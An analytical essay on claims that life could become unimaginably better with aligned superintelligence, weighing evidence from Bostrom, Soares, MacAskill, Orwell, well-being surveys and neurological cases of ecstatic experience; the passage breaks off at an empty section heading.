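# How good the future could become, and what that implies for AI alignment

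## What is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

Some writers on the long-term future of humanity think that life could become far better than anyone can now imagine, and that current ideas of a good life are too limited to show how much better. The view comes up most often in discussions of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every domain, because many of these writers expect such a system to determine whether that better future arrives.

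Nate Soares states the claim compactly in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI; Rob Bensinger compiled the essay from a shorter draft and some conversations. Soares calls aligned superintelligence the best bet for turning the universe's resources into flourishing, fun, art, adventure and friendship. In a footnote to that sentence, he adds that his own concept of what makes life worth living is "very likely an impoverished one today". He thinks a friendly superintelligence could guide people to "even cooler versions of things like 'art' and 'adventure'", and that the limit of how good the universe could become "likely far surpasses what any human today can concretely imagine".

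In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Fitch provisionally defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't specify the intellect's goals. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity on reflection, would want it to pursue. A superintelligence for which that work has succeeded is "aligned" or, in the older term, "friendly". Soares's "easy" version of the problem is to aim an AI at one limited task, stopping dangerous AI from spreading. His "hard" version is to aim it at open-ended goals that nobody can yet write down, and only an AI aligned in this second way could guide anyone to better art.

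### Four claims in one footnote

The footnote is two sentences long, and a reader can easily swallow it whole or reject it whole. Together with the conclusion that people usually draw from it, it contains four claims:

1. Present conceptions of a good life are poor.
2. Achievable value, the most good that a civilisation could bring about within the limits of physics and the resources it can reach, is far higher than anyone now pictures.
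3. A friendly superintelligence could guide people towards it.
4. A great deal therefore depends on whether superintelligent AI is aligned.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

The second claim, that the ceiling is high, doesn't follow from our having a poor picture of it. An Independent article on Bostrom's recent work describes a mythical medieval land of plenty where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Full refrigerators and delivery apps have more or less brought it about. It was a hungry person's utopia, and a poor one. But a poor picture can overrate some goods as well as leave others out, and a corrected version might have a top only modestly above the old one. The second claim needs a reason to think that whatever is missing is large, and the footnote contains none. Soares himself doubts one obvious candidate. He would love to see what a Matrioshka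 mind (a mind running on a computer the size of a star) could do, but he isn't confident that minds that began as human become more interesting, or have more fun, at that scale. The extra matter might just let them prove more theorems. His limit is also on how good "the universe" could become, and larger numbers of happy lives would raise that total even if no single life ever improved much on the best ones lived today.

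Someone could also agree that the future could be very good but think that people will get there without superintelligence. Soares half agrees. He thinks that an absurdly large number of present-day human minds, working together well and very slowly, could probably do a decent amount of what a superintelligence would do. But his default guess is that permanently giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse, because intelligence solves problems in general and working out what the future should look like is one more problem. I think this is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that more intelligence helps in finding out what is worth wanting, as it does in engineering.

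*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, raises a more practical doubt about whether superintelligence could bring the benefits its advocates foresee. It finds too little reason to believe that developers are close enough to a system that could resolve major human problems. That conclusion is largely about how soon such a system might arrive. Soares says what could happen without giving a date, so a reader can accept both claims.

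The last step, to the importance of alignment, depends on a premise about what happens without it. Soares bases that importance on his expectation that, by default, AI built with anything like current techniques will turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland". He uses the gap between what unaided humans and a friendly superintelligence could achieve to argue instead that humanity shouldn't permanently give up on building superintelligence. A better possible future makes the loss from misaligned AI bigger, but it isn't evidence that the loss is likely. *The Problem*, a later statement by MIRI, keeps the pessimistic premise and says the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

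Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, questions the common assumption that a future under human control would obviously be far better than one under uncontrolled AI. He cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on the reduction of suffering, who puts only a 52 percent probability on the claim that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering in expectation. Tomasik's estimate covers only suffering, so it doesn't undermine the view of people who also count missing joy, art and friendship as a loss. But someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could accept everything in the footnote and still see little at stake in whether humans control the AI.

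### How unimaginable would it be?

In the main text Soares writes that the best possible future would probably look "unrecognizably alien", but he partly qualifies this in his next footnote. He thinks some people overestimate how unimaginable the future is, out of a sense of modesty. If someone showed it to him, he thinks there is a decent chance he would recognise the machinery, such as computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) or computers wrapped around black holes. If someone decoded the experiences running on those machines, he would expect to see many minds having fun, some of it in ways he would also consider fun. He thinks an ancient Roman would recognise less, because people now know much more about the universe and where it is going. He adds that the future may well shock him in some ways anyway.

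A person could recognise the outline of a good future without being able to appreciate a particular pleasure in it. Soares says that he won't understand the memes of his niece's generation without a lot more context, "never mind a posthuman's varieties of happiness". (A posthuman is a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human can reach unaided.) To understand those varieties of happiness, he would need the context and quite possibly a much bigger and deeply changed mind.

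This makes the claim about how good the future could become easier to believe, because it no longer depends on a future we can't describe at all, but it also makes the claim harder to test. If only a changed mind can feel how good some posthuman pleasure is, both sceptics and enthusiasts today have to judge it from descriptions.

William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, is more cautious about the outline as well. He thinks people should act as though they had "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like", given how much moral progress may lie ahead and how much people still have to learn about what is possible. He offers this as a rule for action, to warn against committing to one vision now, so it doesn't strictly contradict Soares's guess about black holes.

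### Where the idea comes from

"Fun" is close to a technical term in Soares's circle. It goes back at least to *Singularity Fun Theory*, a 2002 web page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The page opens with questions that include how much fun there is in the universe, how the supply depends on intelligence, and whether anyone will ever run out. Yudkowsky was answering a worry that very long-lived and very intelligent beings would get bored. He wanted to describe at least one inexhaustible kind of fun that a thoughtful person could accept, and proposed emotional involvement in an ever-growing supply of new problems. His aim was narrower than Soares's, since one good kind of posthuman life would have been enough for him. He called his reasoning "rather shaky" because it assumed that part of the human mind's design would last indefinitely.

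Bostrom started from experience in his "Letter from Utopia" (reposted by Qualia Computing in *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*). A voice from the future asks readers to remember the best moment of their lives and the thought that may have come with it: "I was sleeping; now I am awake." Within the hour, ordinary life returns. Many readers will have felt in such moments that their everyday sense of how good life can be was too low. That feeling can't establish that such moments could last, or that anything far better is possible. In other essays on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow human limits, Bostrom made the more general claim that humans can reach only a few of the possible modes of being.

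Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a series of posts in 2008 and 2009. He had in mind George Orwell's complaint that writers keep failing to describe a utopia, or a heaven, where an ordinary person would want to live. The *Fun Theory* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the posts, quotes Yudkowsky's fear that this failure saps people's motivation to work for a better future at all. The series, also called *Fun Theory*, is described as "a concrete theory of transhuman values" and is part of a wider thesis that human values are complex, meaning that they have many parts that don't reduce to one.

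The LessWrong entry also suggests that an "impoverished" conception of the good life is a poor grasp of something one already cares about. Its editors say that fun theory should serve the values people already have, except any, such as bloodlust, that they would be glad to lose on reflection, and that it shouldn't invent new ones. Soares similarly wants human values to mature, but thinks that any standard by which they count as flawed must be one that human brains already point to in some way. Yudkowsky's proposal for such a standard is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

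More recent work has shifted the question. According to The Independent, Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do, and what the point of their existence would be, once technology had solved today's problems and AI did everything for them. MacAskill's essays for the research organisation Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, are about how much of the achievable value humanity is likely to get. MacAskill says that people asked to picture utopia tend to describe a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what they now want. He suspects that the improvement from today's world to that society may be very small compared with the improvement from there to the best feasible futures.

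### Better by what measure?

Most of these writers have in mind a civilisation at or near technological maturity, the state of having nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. In reply to doubts that technology has a final limit, Vinding argues in *What might we infer about optimized futures?* that it could have one even if present estimates of that limit are badly wrong, and that denying any limit is the bolder claim. A limit on technology would not by itself determine how much good a civilisation could do with it.

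That depends in part on what makes a life go well for whoever lives it. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the three main theories. According to hedonism, only conscious experience counts, with pleasant experiences making a life better and unpleasant ones making it worse. According to preference-satisfactionism, a life goes well so far as people get what they want, in some sense of "want". Defenders of an objective list hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are also good for a person in their own right. At present the three theories have much the same practical implications, because money, schooling and health help a life go well on all of them, but a civilisation that could design its own inhabitants would have to choose between them.

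Suppose the energy of one star could be used to create one of three kinds of beings. The first are what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. In this example, they also have no wants. The second kind feel almost nothing but have a great many strong wants about distant events, all of which are satisfied. The third are people who study, make things, love their friends and understand a good deal, though their moods are middling and about half of their plans fail. A hedonist would choose the first kind, someone who counts only satisfied preferences would choose the second, and an objective list theorist would choose the third. Each would think that the other two choices waste most of the value the star's energy could have produced.

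The four claims therefore mean different things under different theories of well-being. For a hedonist, the ceiling is the amount of pleasure that matter and energy can support, and art and adventure are means to pleasure, perhaps inefficient ones. On the preference view, it is hard to see how anyone's conception of a good life could be poor, unless the preferences that count are those the person would have after learning and thinking more. Soares's list of flourishing, beauty, adventure and friendship fits best with the objective-list theory, and the LessWrong entry treats maximising pleasure alone as a mistake. A hedonist could agree with Soares and the entry that the ceiling is very high and still expect a friendly superintelligence to lead people to a future without art.

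## Why think that our ideas of a good life are poor?

Soares only asserts that present conceptions of a good life are poor, but Bostrom had argued for something close to it almost twenty years earlier. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), Bostrom notes that chimpanzees don't have the brains to understand human ambitions, philosophies or the finer points of human relationships. Human brains have biological limits too, so people may be just as unable to form a realistic sense of what a posthuman would care about. He concludes that the ways of living open to people now are a tiny part of what physics permits, and that it is "not farfetched to suppose" that the rest includes some extremely valuable ways of living, relating, feeling and thinking.

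Bostrom calls such a way of living a mode of being, which he later defined as a set of capacities and other general parameters of life. In the human mode, people live for seven or eight decades, have a few senses and a three-pound brain, and tend to return to much the same mood whatever happens. Some of these parameters clearly could be different, because they already are in other animals. Tortoises live longer than people, and various species have sonar, a magnetic sense or a much better sense of smell.

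The comparison with chimpanzees is loose, though. No explanation could make a chimpanzee understand a mortgage, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require posthumans to have concepts that human language can't express. The limits he has in mind are more like our inability to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read and perfectly remember every book in the Library of Congress. People can still prove theorems about such spheres, which fits Soares's guess that we could recognise the outline of a posthuman future even if we couldn't recognise its pleasures.

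The weakest step is the last one, from a larger space of possible lives to better lives. Human modes of being are among the physically possible ones, so the best possible mode must be at least as good as the best human one, but nothing so far shows that it is better. In the same way, extending a piano's keyboard far beyond the range of human hearing would multiply the number of possible pieces without adding any that people would want to hear.

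One reason to think better lives are possible is that natural selection shaped human capacities to suit survival and reproduction in Pleistocene conditions. It would be quite a coincidence if the best possible life needed exactly those capacities. But natural selection also shaped what people enjoy, and animals tend to like doing what they are equipped to do. The best life, judged by a standard of value that developed alongside human capacities, could easily be one that needs capacities close to those humans already have.

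Bostrom argues that there is a serious possibility of something precious beyond the human range. If Beethoven and Goethe had stayed healthy until today, he says, they might have become rigid old grumps who talked only about their youth, or they might have kept growing as artists to a level that people can barely imagine. Nobody can rule out the second outcome, which gives people a reason to explore. This is a decent argument for exploring, but it doesn't show how much we should expect to find.

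### Wanting more of what people already have

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) claims that some posthuman lives would be very good and accepts that others would be wretched. He considers three capacities (healthspan, cognition and emotion) and sets aside whether enhancing them is feasible, safe or good for society. He argues from what people already value, roughly by asking whether those who have a lot of some capacity want more of it.

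This argument works best for healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. A 20-year-old who doesn't want to live past 90 is guessing, while people who have reached 90 usually want to go on. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, a frail group even for their age. About 41 percent of them wouldn't give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. The people speaking on their behalf had expected them to give up significantly more. Bostrom compares this with paraplegia. Many able-bodied people think it would make life not worth living, but most people who have it find they can live with it. He concedes in a footnote that if the fear of death is irrational, people close to death may be worse judges of another year's value.

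For cognition, Bostrom relies mainly on his own observation of talented people, as he acknowledges. Someone with a musical gift is usually keener to improve than someone without an ear for music. Money and admiration explain part of that. But Bostrom guesses that if people had to spend the rest of their lives in solitary confinement with books, instruments and paints, the most gifted would still work at least as hard on their gifts as anyone else. Extra ability doesn't seem to lose its value to people who already have a lot of it, whereas an extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He concludes that it would be odd if improvements stayed rewarding up to the top of the present human range and became worthless just beyond it. He also notes that the most able people may be the ones who wanted ability most to begin with, in which case their desire for more isn't good evidence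 of what more would be worth.

He finds emotion the hardest case, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. He allows that emotional excellence might have a maximum and that some people alive today might already be near it, but he doubts this because there may be entire emotions that human brains can't produce. He compares us to a child who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. This is a better analogy than the chimpanzee, because the child eventually finds out. Still, the changes that enable a teenager to fall in love also make the teenager want to, so the adult isn't an impartial judge of what the child was missing.

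This evidence suggests that even people near the top of the human range in some capacity would gain from having more of it. If so, the best life available today isn't the best one possible. Bostrom writes that the gains continue "probably beyond" the highest current level of cognition, but only "perhaps" as far as a posthuman one. Forty more healthy years and a somewhat better ear for music would be enough to account for everything he cites, and a life with those improvements would fall well short of one that far surpasses what anyone can imagine.

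### What earlier people could not have wanted

Another argument draws on history and needs no guesses about new capacities. Earlier ideas of a good life look narrow today, so ours will probably look narrow later. George Orwell, writing in *Tribune* as John Freeman (1943), observed that people's ideas of heaven closely reflect their hardships. Pre-industrial people imagined heaven as a place of endless rest, paved with gold, because the average person was overworked and poor. Medieval people sang about spring because it brought milk, fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork.

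Earlier people had moral blind spots as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) say in *No Easy Eutopia* that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank by birth. Often it wasn't at all obvious at the time, even to the victims, that these arrangements were wrong. People who can't see that they are being wronged won't include the remedy in their idea of a better life.

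Yudkowsky (2009), in *Eutopia is Scary*, imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, suspects that most people living a thousand years ago, or even fifty, could have heard a description of today's world as a horrible dystopia, although he thinks today's world is probably much better on the whole.

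The induction is biased because people judge the past by the standards they hold now. Earlier ideals would look poor to them even if values had changed without improving. Yudkowsky similarly observes that people looking back see history as a movement from absurd conditions to normal ones. A fairer test is whether earlier people would have endorsed the changes once they had got over the shock. Franklin's imagined verdict is at least the right kind of evidence, though it is only Yudkowsky's guess about him. It is hard to picture many people from any century objecting to the decline of infant mortality and famine.

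Much of the improvement in people's lives since the Middle Ages has come from more people getting things that people already wanted. A medieval farmer didn't need a richer idea of the good life to want her children to survive the winter. Goods that nobody then could have asked for are harder to list. Two might be understanding why stars shine and hearing a full orchestra while washing the dishes. These are real additions to life, but it would be bold to claim that they make the best lives of today several times better than the best lives of 1400.

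The historical record covers changes in circumstances, knowledge and morals, so it gives decent support to the prediction that present ideals contain serious moral mistakes and leave out some goods. But the people in that record all had much the same brains, and their basic capacities for thought or joy never changed a great deal. Using history to predict the value of posthuman life therefore means extrapolating from a different kind of change, and the result could be too low as easily as too high.

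### What people ask for when nothing stops them

A more direct way to learn about people's ideals is to ask them. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested what they call the maximisation principle, the assumption that people would choose the most of every good thing if nothing practical stood in the way. Their first study surveyed 2,392 members of the public in nine places (Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States). Their second covered 27 countries. After removing people who failed a check on where they lived or whether they were paying attention, the researchers analysed 5,650 responses, though the paper's abstract gives 6,239. A commercial survey company recruited the participants online, and the first sample was relatively well educated.

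Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. They wrote their ideal IQ next to a diagram that labelled 100 as average and 160 as exceptionally gifted. They also wrote how long they would choose to live, first if they aged normally and then if a magic pill gave them eternal youth. They could answer "forever" to both questions.

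Most people's answers were modest. On the 0-to-100 scales, they clustered between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose maximum happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers at 228. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and only 120 with a pill that gave eternal youth, though 29 percent said they would like to live forever if they had the pill.

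The researchers had predicted lower answers in what they call holistic cultures, which are those influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They argue that people in these cultures are more likely to expect good and bad to occur together, to see every state as temporary and to think of the self as part of a network. In their view, these beliefs make it less attractive to have the maximum of anything for oneself. The first study counted China, Hong Kong, India and Japan as holistic, and the second added Singapore and South Korea.

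| Ideal for oneself | Study 1, holistic | Study 1, other | Study 2, holistic | Study 2, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scales (0–100) | 74.4 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| IQ | 118.3 | 126.7 | 125.2 | 128.4 |
| Lifespan, normal ageing (median years) | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Lifespan, eternal youth (median years) | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

These differences are small to medium, and the one for IQ nearly vanished in the second study. People in some cultures avoid the ends of any scale, which could produce a gap like this by itself. But the question about lifespan had no scale, and the Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by this definition, had the third and fourth highest ideals of the 27 countries. The researchers also found no reliable overall difference in what people wanted for their society. They didn't measure holistic thinking, but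 inferred its role from which countries scored low.

The modest answers could reflect a failure of imagination or a considered preference for moderation, and which explanation is more plausible depends on the question. On the happiness scale, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and anyone who wants to be able to mourn a friend has a good reason to choose less than that. Most people also stopped short of the top of the health scale, which just meant being completely healthy, and it is much harder to think of a reason to want to be slightly ill. The ideal IQ was a little below the point labelled "above average" on the diagram, which looks like a comfortable spot that people probably picked quickly.

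The lifespan answers look even less considered. In Peru the median answer with eternal youth was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second, while in China it fell from 199.5 to 120. Medians can shift a lot when people favour round numbers, but a settled preference shouldn't change that much between two samples from the same country. Bostrom reports a similar inconsistency in another survey. Only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Yet 64 percent said yes when they were then asked whether living that long would be worth it if it meant a careful diet, regular exercise, and no smoking, alcohol or stress. He suspects that people took the first question as a chance to show a dignified acceptance of death, and the second as a practical choice.

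Asking for a number of years is also odd because it makes people commit in advance. Someone who really had the pill could decide decade by decade and, as Bostrom points out, stop whenever they liked. A person who answers "120" today might well want to keep living when they reach that age.

The best evidence that the moderation is real is the cultural pattern, which appeared on all five scales in both studies and fits what the traditions teach. But people can absorb an ideal of moderation from their culture without thinking about it, just as they can absorb an ideal of excess.

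The survey has a more basic limitation as evidence that our ideas of a good life are poor, because it offered people larger or smaller amounts of goods they already knew. Someone who turns down continuous pleasure might still want a kind of friendship that nobody has yet described. The few people who asked for an IQ above 1,000 may have had no idea what they would do with it.

### Why utopias disappoint

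Novelists and prophets have had more room than survey respondents to describe a good life, and they haven't done much better. Orwell, whose complaint about utopias Yudkowsky had in mind, wrote that H. G. Wells's utopias abolish everything people want to abolish and still appeal to nobody. He contrasted them with the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who seem happy because for once they have enough to eat, and who can enjoy Christmas because it comes once a year. He compared most inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. Orwell concluded that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast.

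Orwell's "perhaps" leaves open two possibilities with very different implications here. People may only be able to picture happiness as relief, in which case their pictures of a good future will be poor however good it turns out to be. Or happiness may really be relief, in which case a world without hardship would have little of it, and pictures of that world disappoint because they are accurate. The example of the Cratchits doesn't settle which is right, since readers learn only how a family seems on the page, not how a contented life feels after thirty years.

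Karnofsky argues that describing a utopia in detail makes it less appealing. He wrote some utopias, collected others, and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. He thinks a detailed description almost automatically sounds dull because it lacks conflict, homogeneous because one account can't show millions of people living differently, and alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name. One of his examples is *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis or whatever else they like. He says nearly every sentence of a summary of the novel sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but he still pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

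The best-rated utopia in Karnofsky's poll said little about daily life. People could do anything that didn't interfere with others, and everyone could afford what they wanted and had strong friendships and enjoyable days. That kind of vision offends fewer people because they can fill it with what they already like. It is also hard to picture, so it doesn't move anyone very much, and it doesn't change readers' ideas of a good life. In a follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky notes that earlier writers had mainly noticed how dull such visions are.

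Yudkowsky thinks writers who imagine utopias go wrong by trying to reassure their readers. In his view, a better future would unsettle people from the present, as the present would unsettle Benjamin Franklin, and writers who make a utopia comfortable remove whatever would have made it different. He tried writing about a better world in which he would be out of place, and included every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. People in this world don't discuss science in public, so that everyone can have the pleasure of discovery, just as they don't give away the end of a film. Yudkowsky cared a great deal about science as public knowledge, but he started to think that the textbooks really should go.

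This clever exercise shows that a person's first list of improvements can leave out something they later find attractive. But it is one author's experience of his own invention, and he couldn't repeat it. Spending weeks inside any imagined world may make it more appealing, whether or not it is any good. He also says that shock proves nothing, since most possible changes are for the worse and only a few discomforts come from things getting better.

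Failed utopias are fair evidence that people are bad at picturing very good lives, but weak evidence about how good such lives could be. People want happy marriages, even though a report of one would also make a dull novel.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a psychological reason why our ideas of a good life fall short of what is possible. People tend to think that their lives would be almost as good as possible if only they had some particular thing. Once they get it, they agree that life is better but notice how much room for improvement remains. The same may be true of whole societies. A future that looks nearly ideal to us would become ordinary to anyone who lived in it long enough, and they would then see that a better one was possible. If that could happen many times, the gap between today's world and a near-best future is much larger than it seems.

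They also warn that people won't always feel dissatisfied when their lives could be better. People in the future could engineer themselves to be content with "tragically mediocre circumstances", and then nobody would notice what was missing. One objection to their suggestion is that if expectations reset after every gain, they would presumably also reset for people who had already reached the best life possible. Those people would wrongly feel that there was still plenty of room for improvement.

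## How much better could a single life be?

Writers who expect much better lives usually start from the best hours that people already have. Human brains can produce these hours, which are far better than ordinary ones, and nothing suggests that they are the best possible. The argument doesn't depend on how many people the future holds or what resources they have.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this argument in the last chapter of *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage reproduced in the forum post *music we lack the ears to hear*. He says that neither the sciences nor the humanities have found an upper bound on how good life could be, and that brief moments of joy, beauty and love point to heights "far beyond our current comprehension". He thinks our descendants could take whatever people value much further, including understanding, adventure and art as well as pleasure, and might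 discover kinds of value that nobody knows about yet. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord says the possible "heights of quality in each of our lives" are part of the vision that inspires him to think about threats to humanity. He is right that nobody has found an upper bound, but hardly anyone has looked for one, and scientists have no way to measure how good the best possible hour would be.

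Bostrom goes further in "Letter from Utopia". The letter's imagined writer says that a reader's best moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. Reaching Utopia takes three changes: making life secure against ageing and disease, expanding cognition, and raising well-being. Expanded cognition would make life there more than a longer run of good moods. The writer, who has lived many kinds of human life, says that some ideas can form only in someone with that much experience. The writer also insists that people could make these changes gradually, much as a baby grows into an adult. But the writer admits that it is a relief when peak moments end, because people are "not built for lasting bliss".

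The argument from best moments therefore supports two hopes, that the best hours could last and that there could be better ones. To illustrate the first with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary hour is worth 1, the best hours are worth 20, and a person gets ten of those a year. At 16 waking hours a day, the year has about 5,800 waking hours and adds up to about 6,000. If every hour were as good as the best, it would add up to about 117,000, nearly twenty times as much, without any new kind of experience. But the gain can't exceed the ratio of the best hours to ordinary ones, so if that ratio is really 3, making the best hours permanent would make life at most three times as good.

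### How far apart are good and very good experiences?

Some people have said that their best moments were worth vastly more than ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They also quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. If "a few seconds" means five, each of those seconds was worth about 60 million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating, and doubt that either would have chosen to die a decade earlier for another such experience.

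In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) tried to estimate the ratio with a survey. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Their hypothesis is that people's most intense pleasures or pains are at least 100 times as intense as their mildest, and that the intense ones are common enough to matter for policy. The rival view is that the range is no more than tenfold, or that anything beyond that is too rare to matter. Gómez-Emilsson had already argued in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019) that the usual rating scales compress a much wider range.

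The researchers recruited people in 2019 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each of them $1.75. They received 110 responses and threw out 13 that looked like the work of bots or people who weren't trying, which left 97 adults aged 21 to 64. Participants named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, wrote briefly about the most intense of each kind, and rated all of them from 0 to 10. Then they answered the main question, which was how many times more intense the top experience had been than the second.

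The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. At least three quarters of the people whose answers were clear and consistent said 1.5 or more. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that if the top experience is twice as intense as the second, it takes only about six steps of that size to cover a hundredfold range. (It actually takes seven, since six doublings make only 64.) They suggest that there are surely more than a handful of steps between the best moment of a person's life and the mildest pleasure.

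That is a lot to infer from one comparison, since the survey didn't ask about the other steps. If a few experiences stand out from everything else in a life, the gap between the first and second could easily be the widest. Asking "how many times" may also have pushed answers up, because 2 is the smallest whole number that expresses any difference. The researchers acknowledge that giving examples might have made people more comfortable reporting small differences.

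The same people's ratings from 0 to 10 implied much smaller ratios. Ratings of 10 and 8 for two pleasures, for example, imply a ratio of 1.25. When asked directly for the ratio, 88 percent of participants gave a larger number than their ratings implied for pleasure, and 86 percent did for pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale more or less evenly up to 8 or 9, then squeeze a huge range into the last point or two. Exaggeration in the direct answers would produce the same mismatch.

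They also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal distribution (a bell curve) or a lognormal one, in which extreme experiences are more common. The lognormal simulation matched the participants' answers better. But they had first rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1, so they compared only the shapes of the distributions, not the size of the ratios. The answers would also have a long tail if a minority of participants tended to give large numbers.

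Self-reported ratios are decent evidence that many people feel their best experience far exceeded their second best, and that a ten-point scale misses some differences near the top. They can't establish that "twice as intense" means the same thing to any two people. Pain ratings in medicine have the same problem. *Measuring Pain With a Flash*, from the Association for Psychological Science, notes that a 7 from a patient with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, is probably much more intense than a 7 from a child with a scraped knee. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk and her colleagues address this with magnitude matching, in which people compare their pain with a different kind of sensation, such as the brightness of a light, but the survey had no such check.

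Even if pleasures were proven to span a hundredfold range, that might tell us little about how good life could become. Suppose the mildest pleasure anyone can notice is worth 0.1, a pleasant lunch is worth 1, and the best hour of a lifetime is worth 10. The best hour is then worth 100 times the mildest pleasure but only ten times the lunch. Very faint pleasures can make the first ratio huge, but the gain from a life of best hours is limited by how much better those hours are than ordinary good ones. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy conclude that the future could be "almost unimaginably better", which is a strong conclusion to draw from 97 people comparing two memories.

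### What unusual brains can do

Rare medical cases are more direct evidence of what a brain can produce. In ecstatic epilepsy, the kind Dostoevsky seems to have had, a seizure begins with bliss, physical well-being and a feeling that everything suddenly makes sense. Picard (2023), in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, counts 52 published cases up to 2016, and her group has identified about 30 patients. She thinks doctors underestimate how common it is, because patients struggle to describe the feeling and fear being thought mentally ill. The ecstatic phase usually lasts a few seconds to half a minute. Patients have described warmth rising from their feet, a body covered in velvet and an "eternal now". One atheist American physicist became a Christian after his seizures.

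Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. By stimulating the upper front part of the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, doctors have reproduced the ecstatic feeling in at least six patients whose seizures already caused it. They also produced it in a patient who had never experienced it. *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, a recent conference abstract by Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, adds three more people without ecstatic epilepsy to the two described in earlier reports. So a small current in the right place can sometimes give people who don't have ecstatic seizures an experience that most people never have. But Picard says that stimulating this area had no such effect in many patients.

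It is hard to tell how good the state is. A 23-year-old woman described in *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* had reported intense bliss in her seizures since she was 12. When her doctors reproduced the feeling exactly with an electrode, she called it a "very pleasant funny sensation of floating" and a sweet shiver in her arms. She doesn't sound like someone who would give up ten years of her life for it. But according to *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus*, some patients don't want to take their medication because they would miss the sensations. Their willingness to risk more seizures is stronger evidence than any questionnaire rating, though people can badly want to repeat something without enjoying it that much.

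Other cases suggest that a person can live for decades with very little distress. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide concentrations and pain insensitivity* (Habib et al., 2019) describes a Scottish woman in her sixties who had barely felt pain in her life. She had a common variant of one gene, FAAH, and was missing a piece of a neighbouring stretch of DNA that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Together these seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, but she also had memory lapses and had often burned or cut herself without feeling it. Her case is good evidence that the lower end of human experience isn't fixed, but much weaker evidence about the upper end, because those questionnaires don't measure joy.

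Meditation may come closest to showing that intense well-being can be voluntary and last longer than a seizure. Some Buddhist traditions teach a series of deeply absorbed states called jhanas, the first of which practitioners describe as rapturous. *Intensive whole-brain 7T MRI case study of volitional control of brain activity in deep absorptive meditation states* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) reports repeated scans of one very experienced meditator in these states and relates the brain activity to the meditator's own ratings. A study of one person can't show how many people could learn to enter these states, or how much better they are than an ordinary good afternoon. The traditional order of the jhanas also complicates measuring a life by intensity of pleasure, since rapture comes early and fades into calm in the later states, which practitioners regard as higher.

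### Raising the whole range of mood

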